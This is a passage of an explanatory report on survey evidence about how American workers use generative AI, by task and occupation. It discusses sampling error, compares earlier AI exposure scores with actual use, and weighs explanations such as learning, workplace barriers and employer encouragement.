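| Collaborate with others on design specifications | 54.8 |
| Design websites or web applications | 54.6 |

At least ten tasks have a rate of zero. Five are medical: assisting practitioners with procedures, collecting specimens from patients, taking patients' measurements, preparing treatment areas and maintaining medical equipment. Others include driving trucks or other vehicles to or at work sites, inspecting electrical systems for defects, presenting menus to customers, arranging deliveries and recording service or repair work.

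Bick and colleagues say that AI currently works on screens and can't drive a truck or draw blood. They also suggest that responsibility and liability may limit its use in work that involves care or safety. Neither explanation fits the last two tasks on the list well, because arranging a delivery and recording a repair are largely paperwork.

A chart of the 37 broader activities shows a similar pattern. O*NET sorts these activities into four families, and the order within each is informative:

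| Family | Highest adoption | Lowest adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Mental processes | Developing objectives and strategies | Evaluating compliance with standards |
| Interacting with others | Resolving conflicts and negotiating | Assisting and caring for others |
| Work output | Working with computers | General physical activities |
| Information input | Getting information | Inspecting equipment and materials |

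Negotiating and motivating others rank above administrative work within their family, so the divide is not simply between working with people and working with information. This is perhaps because managers do a lot of negotiating and motivating and also use AI a lot. Activities differ less than individual tasks do because each activity averages many tasks. The chart's scale ends at 40%, while the highest rate for a single task is 61.3%.

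### High adoption rates and common uses

A task with a high adoption rate can account for little of the economy's AI use, because the rate covers only people who do that task. Among O*NET's 332 task groups, "Design computer or information systems or applications" has an adoption rate of 51.9% but accounts for only 2.0% of the worker-task pairs in which people use AI. "Direct organizational operations, activities, or procedures" has a lower rate, 33.5%, but accounts for 4.1% of those pairs, more than any other group. O*NET lists it for occupations that employ 43% of workers, compared with 11.5% for designing computer systems.

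The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that fewer workers use AI for coding or modeling than for generating ideas, summarizing or translating information, or administrative tasks. This is consistent with a high adoption rate for coding, because relatively few people write code at work but many of those who do use AI for it.

### How an occupation can reach 80% when no task passes 70%

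The highest rate for an occupation is 26 percentage points above the highest rate for a task. Most of this gap probably arises because people in the same occupation use AI for different parts of their jobs.

For example, an occupation with five tasks at 45% each would have a rate of 45% if the same people used AI for all five, and 95% (1 − 0.55⁵) if using AI for one task were unrelated to using it for another.

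A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose a fifth of the workers never use AI, and each of the others has a 56% chance of using it for any given task. The rate for each task is still about 45% (0.8 × 0.56). But nearly everyone in the second group uses AI for at least one task, so the occupation's rate is 79%, about the same as for chief executives.

An occupation's rate also depends on how many tasks its workers do, since each task is another chance to find a use for AI. In most occupations, workers tick between three and six tasks on average. If each task had the same 45% rate, and using AI for one task didn't affect the chance of using it for another, the occupation's rate would be 83% with three tasks and 97% with six.

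The gap is even wider because only the task question is limited to regular use, and many people who use AI do so only occasionally. Among people who told the U.S. Census Bureau that they use AI for at least one work task, 30% had not used it at work in the previous week.

Bick and colleagues' view that no single task explains the highest occupation rates is plausible, but the task rates alone don't prove it, because each one averages everyone who performs the task, whatever their occupation. If equal numbers of programmers and biologists analyzed data, and 90% of the programmers but only 30% of the biologists used AI for it, the task's rate would be 60%, far below the programmers' rate. Ruling this out would require separate rates for each task within each occupation, and many of those would be based on very few answers.

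### How precise are the rates for single occupations?

Even if the survey reached a perfectly random sample, chance would affect who ended up in it. For an adoption rate *p* based on *n* respondents, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For an occupation with a rate of 80%, this gives:

| Respondents in the occupation | Margin of error | Range |
|---|---|---|
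| 20 | ±18 points | 62 to 98% |
| 50 | ±11 points | 69 to 91% |
| 100 | ±8 points | 72 to 88% |
| 400 | ±4 points | 76 to 84% |

The paper doesn't give the number of respondents for each occupation. With 13,920 workers in the combined sample, an occupation needs to employ about one worker in 700 to reach the minimum of 20 respondents. Janitors and fast food workers are common, so their rates should be fairly precise. Computer and information research scientists are a small profession, so their rate, the highest in the ranking, may be based on few responses.

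The survey weights make the true margins of error somewhat larger. If half of 20 respondents count twice as much as the other half, the sample is as informative as 18 equally weighted respondents. The margins also leave out errors that more respondents wouldn't fix, such as bias from a panel whose members are unusually keen on technology.

### What the extreme ranks can tell us

The order of the top ten means little. The first and tenth occupations are 9.1 points apart, and even with 100 respondents in each, the margin of error for that difference would be about 10 points, so their true rates could be equal. The difference between the top and bottom of the ranking is too large to be due to chance. The tenth-highest rate, 78.2%, is 63 points above the tenth-lowest, and even with only 20 respondents in each occupation, the margin of error for that difference would be about 24 points.

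Rankings also tend to exaggerate extremes. Suppose 20 occupations all have a true rate of 75%, and the survey reaches 20 people in each. The chance that at least one occupation will show a rate of 90% or more is about 85%, and the chance that at least one will show 60% or less is similar. A ranking would then show differences between occupations whose true rates are the same. For the same reason, true rates are probably somewhat lower than the published ones for occupations at the very top of the actual list, and somewhat higher for those at the very bottom.

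When few people in an occupation respond, a low estimate could be far below the true rate but only slightly above it. If one of 20 respondents uses AI, the estimate is 5%, but the true rate could be as high as about 25%. So if few animal caretakers responded, they might use AI as much as janitors or stockers do, even though their estimated rate is 5.3%.

This kind of noise is visible in the quarterly data for personal care and service occupations, a broad group that includes animal caretakers, hairdressers and childcare workers. Bick and colleagues report that 19.8% of this group used AI for work in August 2025, 21.8% in November, 37.3% in February 2026 and 20.8% in May. Use is unlikely to have risen by more than two thirds in three months and then fallen straight back, so chance is the more likely explanation. Single occupations within the group have even fewer respondents. Combining four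 waves of similar size halves the margin of error, which is a good reason to prefer the combined ranking to any single quarter's.

The high correlations between waves don't solve this problem, because Bick and colleagues calculated them only for occupations with at least ten respondents in every wave (at least 40 in total) and gave larger occupations more weight. Occupations that barely meet the ranking's minimum of 20 respondents were left out. The correlations are good evidence for the broad order of common jobs, but not for the exact position of rare ones.

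Bick and colleagues report that 60.7% of construction equipment operators use AI, more than double the rate for data entry keyers. If that figure came from 20 respondents, its 95% confidence interval would be about 39% to 82%. Even 39% would be high for a mostly physical job, so chance alone may not explain this surprising result, but the figure is too imprecise to support a theory of AI use in construction.

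### What does a rate of zero mean?

A rate of zero means nobody in the sample who performs the task said they regularly use AI for it. The margin-of-error formula then also gives zero, which wrongly suggests complete certainty. A better measure of the uncertainty is the highest true rate that would still leave a good chance of finding no users in the sample.

A rate of zero among 20 respondents is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. If the true rate were 14%, the chance that 20 randomly chosen people would all be non-users would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. With 100 respondents, the limit falls to about 3%.

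Some zeros are also bound to appear when researchers measure many tasks that rarely involve AI. If 100 tasks each had a true AI use rate of 5% and 20 respondents, about 36 of them would show no use and end up at the bottom of the ranking purely by chance.

A true rate close to zero is easy to believe for collecting specimens or preparing a treatment area, because the work is physical and related medical tasks also have rates of zero. The zero for recording service or repair work is less convincing. Documenting and recording information ranks second among the seven work-output activities, after working with computers, so some repair workers probably use AI for their records.

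## Do predictions of AI exposure match actual use?

Across all occupations, the best exposure scores explain about half of the variation in AI use, and the worst explains almost none. One widely used score implies that more than half of receptionists would use AI, but they have one of the lowest rates of use in the survey.

Researchers published all of these scores at least two years before the survey first included questions about tasks. Economists have since used them to study AI's effects on jobs. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* calls the scores "conjecture" and says nobody can yet compare them with evidence, but the survey makes that comparison possible.

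### How researchers built the scores

Bick and colleagues test six scores from four research teams. Three of the six come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. This team, mostly from OpenAI, asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality of the result. Human raters and GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, sorted O*NET's tasks into three categories:

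- E0, no exposure: the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- E1, direct exposure: a person using a tool like ChatGPT could do the task in half the time.
- E2, exposure with added software: the model alone would not halve the time, but software built on top of it could.

For each occupation, Eloundou and colleagues then calculated three scores from the shares of tasks in the last two categories:

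*α* = E1

*β* = E1 + 0.5 × E2

*ζ* = E1 + E2

Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks, with two in E1, four in E2 and four in E0. Its *α* is 20%, its *β* is 40% and its *ζ* is 60%.

The *α* score measures an occupation's exposure if workers have only a chatbot for text and code. The *ζ* score measures exposure if they also have every useful program that developers could build around the model, such as a tool that searches a company's own documents. The *β* score gives tasks that need such programs half weight, because building and installing the programs takes further investment. In GPT-4's ratings, which Bick and colleagues use, the average occupation has an *α* of 14%, a *β* of 34% and a *ζ* of 55%. Most of the exposure in *β* and *ζ* therefore depends on software beyond the chatbot.

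In *Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) started from human abilities instead of tasks. They used crowdsourced ratings to link ten applications of AI, such as speech recognition and language modeling, to 52 abilities, such as written comprehension and manual dexterity. An occupation scores high if the abilities it relies on most are strongly linked to AI. In a webinar, Seamans (2024) compared surgeons with slaughterhouse workers. Both need steady hands, but surgeons also need a lot of reasoning and problem-solving, which raises their score. Slaughterers and meat packers score in the 2nd percentile.

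Michael Webb (2020) compared the text of AI patents with O*NET's task descriptions, so an occupation scores high if inventors have patented AI for the kind of work it involves. Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock (2018) drew up criteria for judging how suitable each work activity is for machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from data.

Only Eloundou and colleagues wrote after ChatGPT's release, and they said they were not predicting when or how fast people would adopt the technology.

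### When does a worker use AI for a task?

Bick and colleagues connect exposure with use by adding a simple decision to their economic model. In the model, *g_t* is the productivity gain from using AI for task *t*. If *g_t* is 0.5, a worker gets 50% more done in the same time. Halving the time a task takes doubles what a worker can do in an hour, so Eloundou and colleagues in effect predicted which tasks have a *g_t* of at least 1.

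Worker *i* uses AI for task *t* if the gain is greater than the cost of adopting it:

*g_t* > *μ_t* + *ξ_i* + *ε_i,t*

The task barrier, *μ_t*, is the same for everyone who does the task. It could reflect factors such as confidential data or the experimentation needed before AI becomes useful. The personal barrier, *ξ_i*, is the same across all of a worker's tasks and depends on factors like skills, beliefs and experience with AI. The remainder, *ε_i,t*, covers differences between tasks for the same person. For example, a worker might find AI easy to use for coding but awkward for brainstorming.

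Suppose AI would let Maria and James, the invented economics professors, do 50% more research in the same time, a gain of 0.5, and the task barrier for research is 0.1. Maria is comfortable with chatbots and has a personal barrier of 0.2, while James distrusts them and has a personal barrier of 0.6. Ignoring the remainder, Maria's barriers add up to 0.3, less than the gain, so she uses AI for research. James's add up to 0.7, so he doesn't. Now suppose the gain for grading is also 0.5, but university rules on student records raise the task barrier to 0.4. Maria's barriers for grading add up to 0.6, so she grades without AI.

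In this model, a task's adoption rate is the share of its workers whose cost is lower than the gain. Exposure and use can therefore differ for three reasons:

- The task has a high barrier, as grading does for Maria.
- The people who do the task have high personal barriers, as they would if most professors were like James.
- The prediction is wrong. Raters might expect AI to double the speed of grading, when in practice checking its marks takes so long that the real gain is only 10%.

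The cutoff in the scores adds to the mismatch. Workers who face low barriers to using AI would still use it for a task that it could speed up by 90%, but the scores count that task as unexposed, just like a task for which AI is useless.

The model helps to sort possible explanations, but it doesn't test them. The survey doesn't directly measure the gain for each task or either kind of barrier, so a researcher can attribute almost any gap to a high barrier after the fact. The model also doesn't account well for employers. If one hospital bans chatbots and another provides one, their staff face different barriers for the same task, but the model can only represent this as a difference between the workers.

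### How well do the scores fit?

Bick and colleagues compare each score with adoption rates using R², the share of the variation in those rates explained by a straight-line relationship with the score. An R² of 1 means the score predicts every rate perfectly, and an R² of 0 means this relationship explains none of the variation.

| Score | R² across occupations | R² across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues (2021) | 0.53 | not available |
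| Eloundou and colleagues, *ζ* | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Eloundou and colleagues, *β* | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Webb (2020) | 0.23 | not available |
| Eloundou and colleagues, *α* | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018) | 0.006 | not available |

The figures for tasks use O*NET's 332 task groups. The paper's introduction says that the scores explain 5% to 53% of the variation across occupations, but this range leaves out the Brynjolfsson score, which explains 0.6%.

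The Brynjolfsson score had also done poorly in an earlier test. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2022) checked three scores against American job advertisements from 2010 to 2018. Workplaces with high exposure on Webb's score, or on an earlier version of Felten's, went on to advertise more jobs for AI specialists. The link was much less clear for the Brynjolfsson score.

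The weak result for *α* has two likely causes. Ordinary chatbots can now do some things that required added software in 2023, such as generating images, so a score that assumes a text-only chatbot is out of date. The *α* ratings were also unreliable from the start. The correlation between the human raters' scores and GPT-4's was only 0.22 for *α*, compared with 0.65 for *ζ*. If humans and GPT-4 largely disagree about which tasks a chatbot can speed up, their ratings are unlikely to predict who uses one.

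More surprisingly, the best fit comes from a score that predates ChatGPT. Rai offers a possible reason in a working paper, which argues that the Felten and Eloundou scores largely measure how much a job involves thinking rather than manual work, and not anything specific to AI. Webb's score doesn't have this problem, according to Rai, and it fits the survey less well. If Rai is right, much of the R² of 0.53 may simply reflect that office workers use AI more than manual workers do, which could have been predicted without an exposure score.

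Felten's lead over *ζ* is too small to mean much, though a Danish study, *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026), gives it some weak support. The study tested several exposure scores on 2,799 firms. Firms whose exposure was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance from the average) were 6.9 percentage points more likely to adopt AI when exposure was measured by Felten's score, 3.8 points by Eloundou's and 0.7 points by Webb's. But these estimates are uncertain enough that the true figures could be the same. The study also looked at firms' use of technologies such as machine vision and voice recognition, not workers' use of generative AI.

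Sampling error explains little of the variation in adoption that the scores don't predict. Occupations' adoption rates have a correlation of about 0.82 between waves, and averaging four waves removes much of the remaining noise. The standard formula for the reliability of this average is 4*r* ÷ (1 + 3*r*), where *r* is the correlation between single waves. It gives about 0.95 for occupations and, with a correlation of 0.75, about 0.92 for task groups. A perfect prediction could therefore reach an R² of more than 0.9, at least for occupations and task groups with enough respondents in every wave.

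### Why the scores say little about individual workers

The fit is much worse for individual workers. The *ζ* score explains 8.1% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI, and Felten's score explains 8.6%. Because each score is the same for everyone in an occupation, it can't explain more of the variation than a worker's exact occupation does, which is only 17.6%. Each score explains slightly less than half of that maximum.

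An occupation's exposure score can explain only a small share of the variation in individual AI use, because it is the same for workers who use AI and workers who don't. Suppose half of all workers are in occupations where 30% use AI, and the other half are in occupations where 60% do. A score that predicted both rates perfectly would still explain only 9% of the variation between individuals.

Bick and colleagues also look at each task that each worker performs. At this level, *ζ* explains 2.8% of the variation in AI use, the task itself explains 10.7%, and the worker's occupation explains 11.1%. Knowing someone's occupation is therefore slightly more useful than knowing the task for guessing whether they use AI for it.

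### The largest misses

To find the occupations that the scores predict worst, Bick and colleagues fit a straight line to the *ζ* scores and the adoption rates. The prediction for each occupation is the rate the line gives for its score. The 54% for receptionists is therefore the rate that would be typical in this survey for an occupation with that score, not a forecast that Eloundou and colleagues made.

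| Occupation | Predicted % | Actual % | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54.0 | 7.6 | −46.4 |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61.0 | 16.8 | −44.2 |
| Bank tellers | 51.8 | 18.1 | −33.6 |
| Customer service representatives | 61.0 | 30.1 | −30.9 |
| Operations research analysts | 61.0 | 33.0 | −28.0 |
| Information security analysts | 57.3 | 85.4 | +28.1 |
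| Laundry and dry-cleaning workers | 20.6 | 49.0 | +28.5 |
| Special education teachers | 38.6 | 70.9 | +32.3 |
| Industrial electrical and electronics repairers | 34.2 | 73.2 | +39.0 |
| Computer and office machine repairers | 36.0 | 75.7 | +39.7 |
| Construction equipment operators | 19.5 | 60.7 | +41.2 |

Some misses result partly from the method. Several unrelated occupations have a prediction of exactly 61.0%, which suggests that this is the highest possible prediction, for an occupation whose every task is exposed. If so, the method must underestimate use in any occupation where more than 61% of workers use AI. The prediction for information security analysts is close to that maximum and is still among the largest misses. For tasks, the maximum seems to be 27.8%, so the method must also underestimate popular uses such as developing models of systems, which has an actual rate of 55.5%.

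### Why do clerical workers use AI less than predicted?

Chance can't explain the gap for receptionists. If 54% of all receptionists used AI, the probability of finding two or fewer users in a sample of only 20 would be about one in 20,000. The online panel isn't a good explanation either, since it probably leans toward AI users.

Bick and colleagues suggest two barriers to AI use in clerical work. The first is that clerical workers may have fewer of the technical skills that make AI useful, or less to gain from working faster. The second is that their work tends to follow fixed procedures and often involves confidential records. The task results fit the second explanation fairly well, because several of the tasks where use falls furthest below the prediction are in medicine, where privacy and liability matter most. Only 4.9% of people who prescribe treatments or devices use AI for it, compared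 with a predicted 25.5%. For preparing health or medical documents, the rate is 14.6%, compared with a predicted 27.8%.

But confidentiality can't be the whole explanation. Personal financial advisors and information security analysts also handle sensitive information, and about 80% or more of them use AI. Perhaps it matters who chooses the software. A financial advisor may be able to find a compliant way to use AI, while a medical secretary has to work with whatever the hospital has installed. The skills explanation has exceptions too. Operations research analysts use mathematics and software to solve business problems, so they are unlikely to lack technical skills, but their rate of AI use is 28 points below the prediction.

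Eloundou and colleagues had noticed some of this difficulty. Their raters tended to have trouble rating tasks that another technology already does well, such as making reservations, and tasks for which rules or customs call for human judgment or empathy. Both descriptions fit a lot of clerical and customer service work. A receptionist with good scheduling software may have little use for a chatbot, even one that could also do the scheduling.

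Part of the gap may arise because employers use AI that their workers don't. Suppose a clinic installs an AI system that answers patients' calls. Answering calls would correctly count as exposed under the *ζ* score, but the receptionist might truthfully report not using generative AI. The survey would then record no adoption for a task that AI was already doing.

Other data show a similar pattern. Adhikari (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence & Labor*, compared seven exposure scores with conversations on Anthropic's Claude and found less use than the scores predicted in office and administrative jobs and more in computing jobs. Chat records are weaker evidence than a second survey would be, but they don't depend on the same online panel.

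### Why do some occupations use AI more than predicted?

Some occupations use AI more than Bick and colleagues predicted, which they attribute mainly to autonomy. People who decide how to do their own work face fewer obstacles to trying AI and may have more reason to get more done. This explanation is plausible for research scientists and for chief executives, whose usage rate is 79.7%, compared with a predicted 52.4%.

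*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of 35 European countries, provides some support. Workers in exposed jobs were more likely to use AI if they had formal qualifications, did a lot of abstract work and had a say in their organization's decisions. These are correlations, and people with a say in decisions differ from their colleagues in many other ways. The finding is also limited to exposed jobs, so it doesn't explain high use where exposure is low.

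Autonomy is a much less convincing explanation for AI use among laundry workers and construction equipment operators, because the survey doesn't measure autonomy and neither job is an obvious example of it. Bick and colleagues add that people can use AI for coding, lesson plans and directions without much training. Lesson plans could explain the high rate among special education teachers. Directions might explain why 55.9% of shuttle drivers and chauffeurs say they use AI, although some may have been thinking of ordinary navigation apps.

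Data errors are a more serious possibility here than for receptionists. As in the ranking of occupations, chance in small samples could have produced some of the most extreme results. A construction equipment operator who answers online surveys for money may also be unusually comfortable with technology for that occupation, whereas most office workers are used to filling in forms on a screen. Careless answers also distort the results more in rare occupations. If ten respondents choose the wrong job title and say yes to every question, they will hardly affect the rate for retail workers, but they could sharply raise the rate for an occupation with 25 respondents.

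Some of the results for tasks are similarly odd. The rate of AI use for positioning tools or equipment is 34.1%, against a predicted 9.2%, and it is hard to see how a chatbot helps a third of the people who do this. The higher rates for researching laws (50.1%) and investigating problems in an organization (49.7%) are easier to believe, because both involve a lot of reading and writing. The large gaps between predicted and actual use are therefore better evidence that clerical workers face real barriers than that manual workers have found hidden uses.

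### Comparing AI with the worker

*Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different explanation for the gaps, which economists call comparative advantage. Whether AI is worth using for a task depends both on how well AI can do it and on how well and how cheaply the worker can.

Suppose an AI service can write routine letters for $3 each. A clerk who earns $20 an hour and writes ten letters in that time costs the employer $2 per letter. A manager who earns $80 an hour and writes equally fast costs $8 per letter. The task is equally exposed to AI in both jobs, but AI saves money only on the manager's letters. This could help explain why clerical workers use AI less than their exposure suggests, without assuming that they lack skills.

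In Bick and colleagues' model, by contrast, everyone who does a given task gains the same amount from AI, and only the costs differ. The two approaches also suit different decisions, because wages matter a lot to an employer deciding whether to buy an AI system but less to an employee deciding whether to open a free chatbot.

Lindenlaub and colleagues linked the survey answers of nearly 10,000 German employees to information on workers and their workplaces. They estimated how productive workers are relative to their pay, and used exposure scores to estimate how productive AI is at each task. They then used these estimates and the number of people who had adopted AI to infer what it costs its users in each task. The resulting index explains almost 60% of the variation in AI use across occupations, compared with 14% for exposure alone. The two approaches give substantially different results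 for about 30% of workers.

The improvement is large, but the comparison is biased toward the new index because its cost estimates come from data on adoption, which the index is meant to explain. An exposure score uses no such data. The 60% is therefore better evidence that costs and wages matter than that the index could predict adoption somewhere new. The German figure of 14% is well below the 50% that *ζ* explains in the United States, but this doesn't show that exposure matters less in Germany, because the surveys are from different years and the researchers used different models.

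### Different AI models give different scores

Exposure scores can also depend on which AI model does the rating. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three newer models Eloundou and colleagues' criteria and the same list of tasks. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6, and agreement between ratings was as low as 57%.

Researchers compared the original GPT-4 ratings with ratings from ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*. Depending on the model, estimates of the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect ranged from 14% to 51%, and estimates of the share of occupations at high risk ranged from 3% to 51%. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini ranked them much lower.

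The differences in average exposure wouldn't affect the R² figures in the survey comparison. If one model gave every occupation twice the score that another did, the two sets of scores would predict adoption equally well. The disagreement about which jobs are most exposed matters more. Yin told Northwestern that the models' rankings "barely correlate with each other." Bick and colleagues used only the original GPT-4 ratings, so their R² of 0.50 for *ζ* and their list of the largest misses might be quite different with another model's ratings.

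The choice of model can also change conclusions about jobs. Yin and colleagues used the different models' ratings to estimate AI's effects on the labor market across US counties. The estimate was negative and statistically significant with one model's ratings, but positive and insignificant with another's.

Replacing the old ratings with new ones has its own problems. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) criticizes the original scores for being tied to a 2023 model and an American list of tasks. But Yin and colleagues warn that when researchers rerun the old criteria with a newer model, they can't tell how much of the change comes from better technology and how much from a different rater. They also consider the method circular, because AI is judging its own abilities. In *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, Yin recommends that researchers keep exposure scores but publish a range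 of estimates instead of a single number.

Data on actual use could help researchers choose between competing ratings. But the ratings that best match use in 2026 may not be the most accurate about what AI can do. A model that rated receptionists' work as unexposed would fit the survey better, even if receptionists don't use AI only because their employers don't allow it.

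## Why do some workers use AI while others doing the same work do not?

Exposure scores can't explain why one worker uses AI for research and another doesn't, because everyone who does a task gets the same score. In the survey, who the worker is predicts AI use much better than which task they are doing.

Bick and colleagues measured this by predicting, for each of the 55,634 worker-task pairs, whether the worker uses AI for the task. They did this three times, with different information:

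| Information behind the prediction | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| The task | 11.2% |
| The task and the worker's age, sex, race and education | 12.7% |
| The task and the worker's identity | 44.0% |

In the first row, every task has its own average, which economists call a fixed effect. The prediction for anyone who does academic research is the adoption rate for that task. In the last row, every worker has an average too, so the prediction for research is higher for Maria, who also uses AI to write tests, than for James, who doesn't use AI for any task.

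Calculating a separate average for each of more than 11,000 workers would explain about a fifth of the variation even if people ticked boxes at random, because each average would partly reflect chance. The percentages are therefore adjusted R², which subtracts the improvement in R² expected from chance alone.

A worker's identity here covers everything that stays the same across that person's tasks, including occupation, employer and manager as well as skills and curiosity, so the 44% reflects more than personality. Age, sex, race and education add only 1.5 percentage points to what the task explains, so most of the differences are between people who are similar in these respects.

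### How much of this comes from the questionnaire?

People who say they don't use AI for their job are counted as non-users for every task. If a worker with five tasks in the data uses AI but forgets about it when answering, the same mistake appears in all five and looks like a stable personal trait.

A rough calculation shows how much this one answer matters. Suppose workers differ only in whether they use AI at all, and users choose at random which tasks to use it for. If *u* is the share of workers who use AI and *p* is the share of worker-task pairs with AI use, then knowing who the users are explains this much of the variation:

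*p*(1 − *u*) ÷ *u*(1 − *p*)

The survey's approximate values of 44% for *u* and 20% for *p* give a result of 32%. Most of the personal effect could therefore simply be the difference between users and non-users. That difference is real if people answer correctly, but it is little evidence of whether using AI for one task leads people to use it for another.

How users answer the survey could add to the effect. Some tick every task for which they have ever tried AI, while others tick only the most obvious one, so two people who work the same way would appear to differ in their AI use.

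### The learning hypothesis

Bick and colleagues suggest that experience explains part of the difference between workers. Someone who uses AI for one task learns how to write prompts and which answers to distrust, and can then apply this knowledge elsewhere. In the paper's model of adoption costs, experience lowers the personal barrier:

*ξ_i* = starting barrier − *θ* × *E_i*

Here *E_i* is the worker's experience with AI, and *θ* is how much each unit of experience lowers the barrier.

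James didn't use AI for research because the gain was 0.5 and his barriers added up to 0.7, of which 0.6 was personal. Suppose he starts using it to translate papers, where the barriers are the same but the gain is 0.9. If five months of practice lower his personal barrier by 0.05 a month, it falls to 0.35. His barriers to using AI for research then add up to 0.45, less than the gain of 0.5, so he starts using it for research too.

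Experience with AI and enthusiasm for it go together, so their effects are hard to separate. Maria had a low barrier from the start, so she would have begun early and used AI for many tasks even if practice had taught her nothing. Bick and colleagues therefore looked for evidence of learning among longer-standing users, between a worker's tasks, and between work and home.

### Do longer-standing users apply AI to more tasks?

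Among 6,565 surveyed workers who used AI for at least one task, those who said they were already using it six months earlier applied it to 0.43 more tasks than newer users did. The 95% margin of error is about 0.22 tasks.

Bick and colleagues call this a 9% increase, measured against the average of 4.7 tasks that workers perform. But if 44% of workers use AI and it assists with a fifth of all worker-task pairs, users apply it to only about two tasks each. Measured against those two tasks, the increase is closer to 20%.

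Interpreting the difference as learning requires assuming that early and late adopters were equally inclined to use AI. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that this is doubtful, since keener people probably started sooner. They compare people of the same sex, similar age and the same detailed occupation who perform the same number of tasks, but they don't control for education or anything about the employer. A company that introduced AI a year ago may have set it up for more kinds of work, which would produce the same pattern without any learning.

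### Does using AI for one task lead to using it for others?

Workers who use AI for more of their other tasks are also more likely to use it for any given task. In a simple comparison, workers who use AI for ten percentage points more of their other tasks are about six points more likely to use it for the given task. Differences in workers' enthusiasm for AI alone could explain this pattern.

To remove the effect of enthusiasm, Bick and colleagues use what economists call an instrument. They need something that changes how much AI people use in their other tasks but has no separate connection with whether they use it for the task at hand. Their choice is the popularity of AI among other people who do those other tasks. For Priya, the invented market research analyst, and the task of writing reports, the method works like this:

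1. For each of Priya's other tasks, calculate what share of the other workers who do it use AI for it.
2. Average these shares. The result is how much AI Priya would use in her other tasks if she behaved like everyone else who does them.
3. Use this average to predict how much AI she uses in those tasks.
4. Test whether workers with a higher predicted use are more likely to use AI for writing reports.

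Suppose another analyst, Daniel, also writes reports. Priya's other tasks involve a lot of data, and an average of 50% of other workers use AI for each one. Daniel spends more time interviewing customers, and the average for his other tasks is 20%. In the version with controls for broad occupation, this 30-point difference predicts that the share of other tasks for which Priya uses AI will be about 18 percentage points higher than Daniel's. That higher share predicts that she will be 10 points more likely to use AI for writing reports.

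The estimates depend on how closely the researchers match people by occupation:

| Occupation controls | Simple comparison | Estimate with the instrument | Standard error | Strength of the instrument (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 436 |
| Broad | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 93 |
| Detailed | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 6.7 |

An estimate of 0.70 means that a 10-point increase in AI use in a worker's other tasks raises use in the task at hand by 7.0 points. With broad controls, the increase is 5.4 points. The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate.

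With detailed controls, the estimate falls to 0.13, and the standard error is so large that the true value could be anywhere from −0.54 to 0.80. The F statistic measures how well the instrument predicts AI use in the other tasks, and economists usually want it to be at least 10. Bick and colleagues report this estimate in an appendix and call it unreliable.

The instrument is weak here because people in the same detailed occupation see nearly the same ten tasks. Their averages differ mainly because they tick different boxes, which leaves too little variation for a useful comparison.

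The 0.13 figure therefore isn't evidence against learning, but without it the evidence for learning comes from comparing people in different occupations. Even the version with broad controls compares accountants with market research analysts, for example. Such comparisons are reliable only if people who are keen on technology don't choose occupations, or tasks within them, where AI is popular. Bick and colleagues think this is unlikely to be true across all occupations, and it may not be true within broad groups either.

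The effect could also come from access instead of learning. If Priya's employer buys a chatbot subscription for her data analysis, she can use the same subscription for her reports. This makes AI cheaper to use for reports, even if using it for data analysis taught her nothing useful for writing them.

### Does using AI at work lead to using it at home?

Bick and colleagues used the same kind of instrument to test whether AI use spreads from work to private life. For 11,609 workers, they predicted AI use at work from how popular AI is for each worker's tasks. They estimate that using AI at work makes a person 50 percentage points more likely to use it outside work, with a margin of error of about 25 points.

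Unlike the comparison between tasks, this connection can't result from the skipped question, because the survey asks everyone about AI use outside work, including people who don't use AI in their jobs.

But the estimate is higher than the 37 points in the simple comparison between people who use AI at work and people who don't. If enthusiasts use AI everywhere, the simple comparison should be too high, and using the instrument should give a lower estimate. The gap could be due to chance, or people whose tasks suit AI could also differ from others at home, for example by spending more of their free time at a computer. The broad occupation controls would remove only part of such a difference.

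Learning could also spread from home to work. Mert Demirer, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), suggests in *Discussion of “Mind the Gap”* (Demirer, 2026) that people who don't use AI privately may be less likely to use it in their jobs. Bick and colleagues don't test this.

All three results are consistent with people learning from experience, and together they are more convincing than any one alone. But each could also arise if people who are keen on AI, or who have better access to it, tend to do different work. The results make learning a plausible explanation but don't show how important it is.

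### Do employers make the difference?

Two people with the same tasks may work for employers with very different attitudes to AI. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, which draws on the same US survey as the task study, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that employer encouragement was by far the best predictor of whether workers use AI. The task study doesn't measure encouragement, but the same three economists and two colleagues in Germany asked about it in a survey of workers in the United States and six European countries, conducted in mid-2025 and early 2026 and reported in *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). In early 2026, 43% of the American workers used AI for their jobs, compared with 32% of the Europeans.

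In that round, the researchers also asked workers whether their employers encouraged them to use AI, gave them AI tools or trained them. Among workers who received none of these, 10% used AI, compared with 21% of those who received only tools and 47% of those who received only encouragement. Training made no difference once the researchers took encouragement and tools into account. They also controlled for country, age, education, sex, industry, occupation and firm size.

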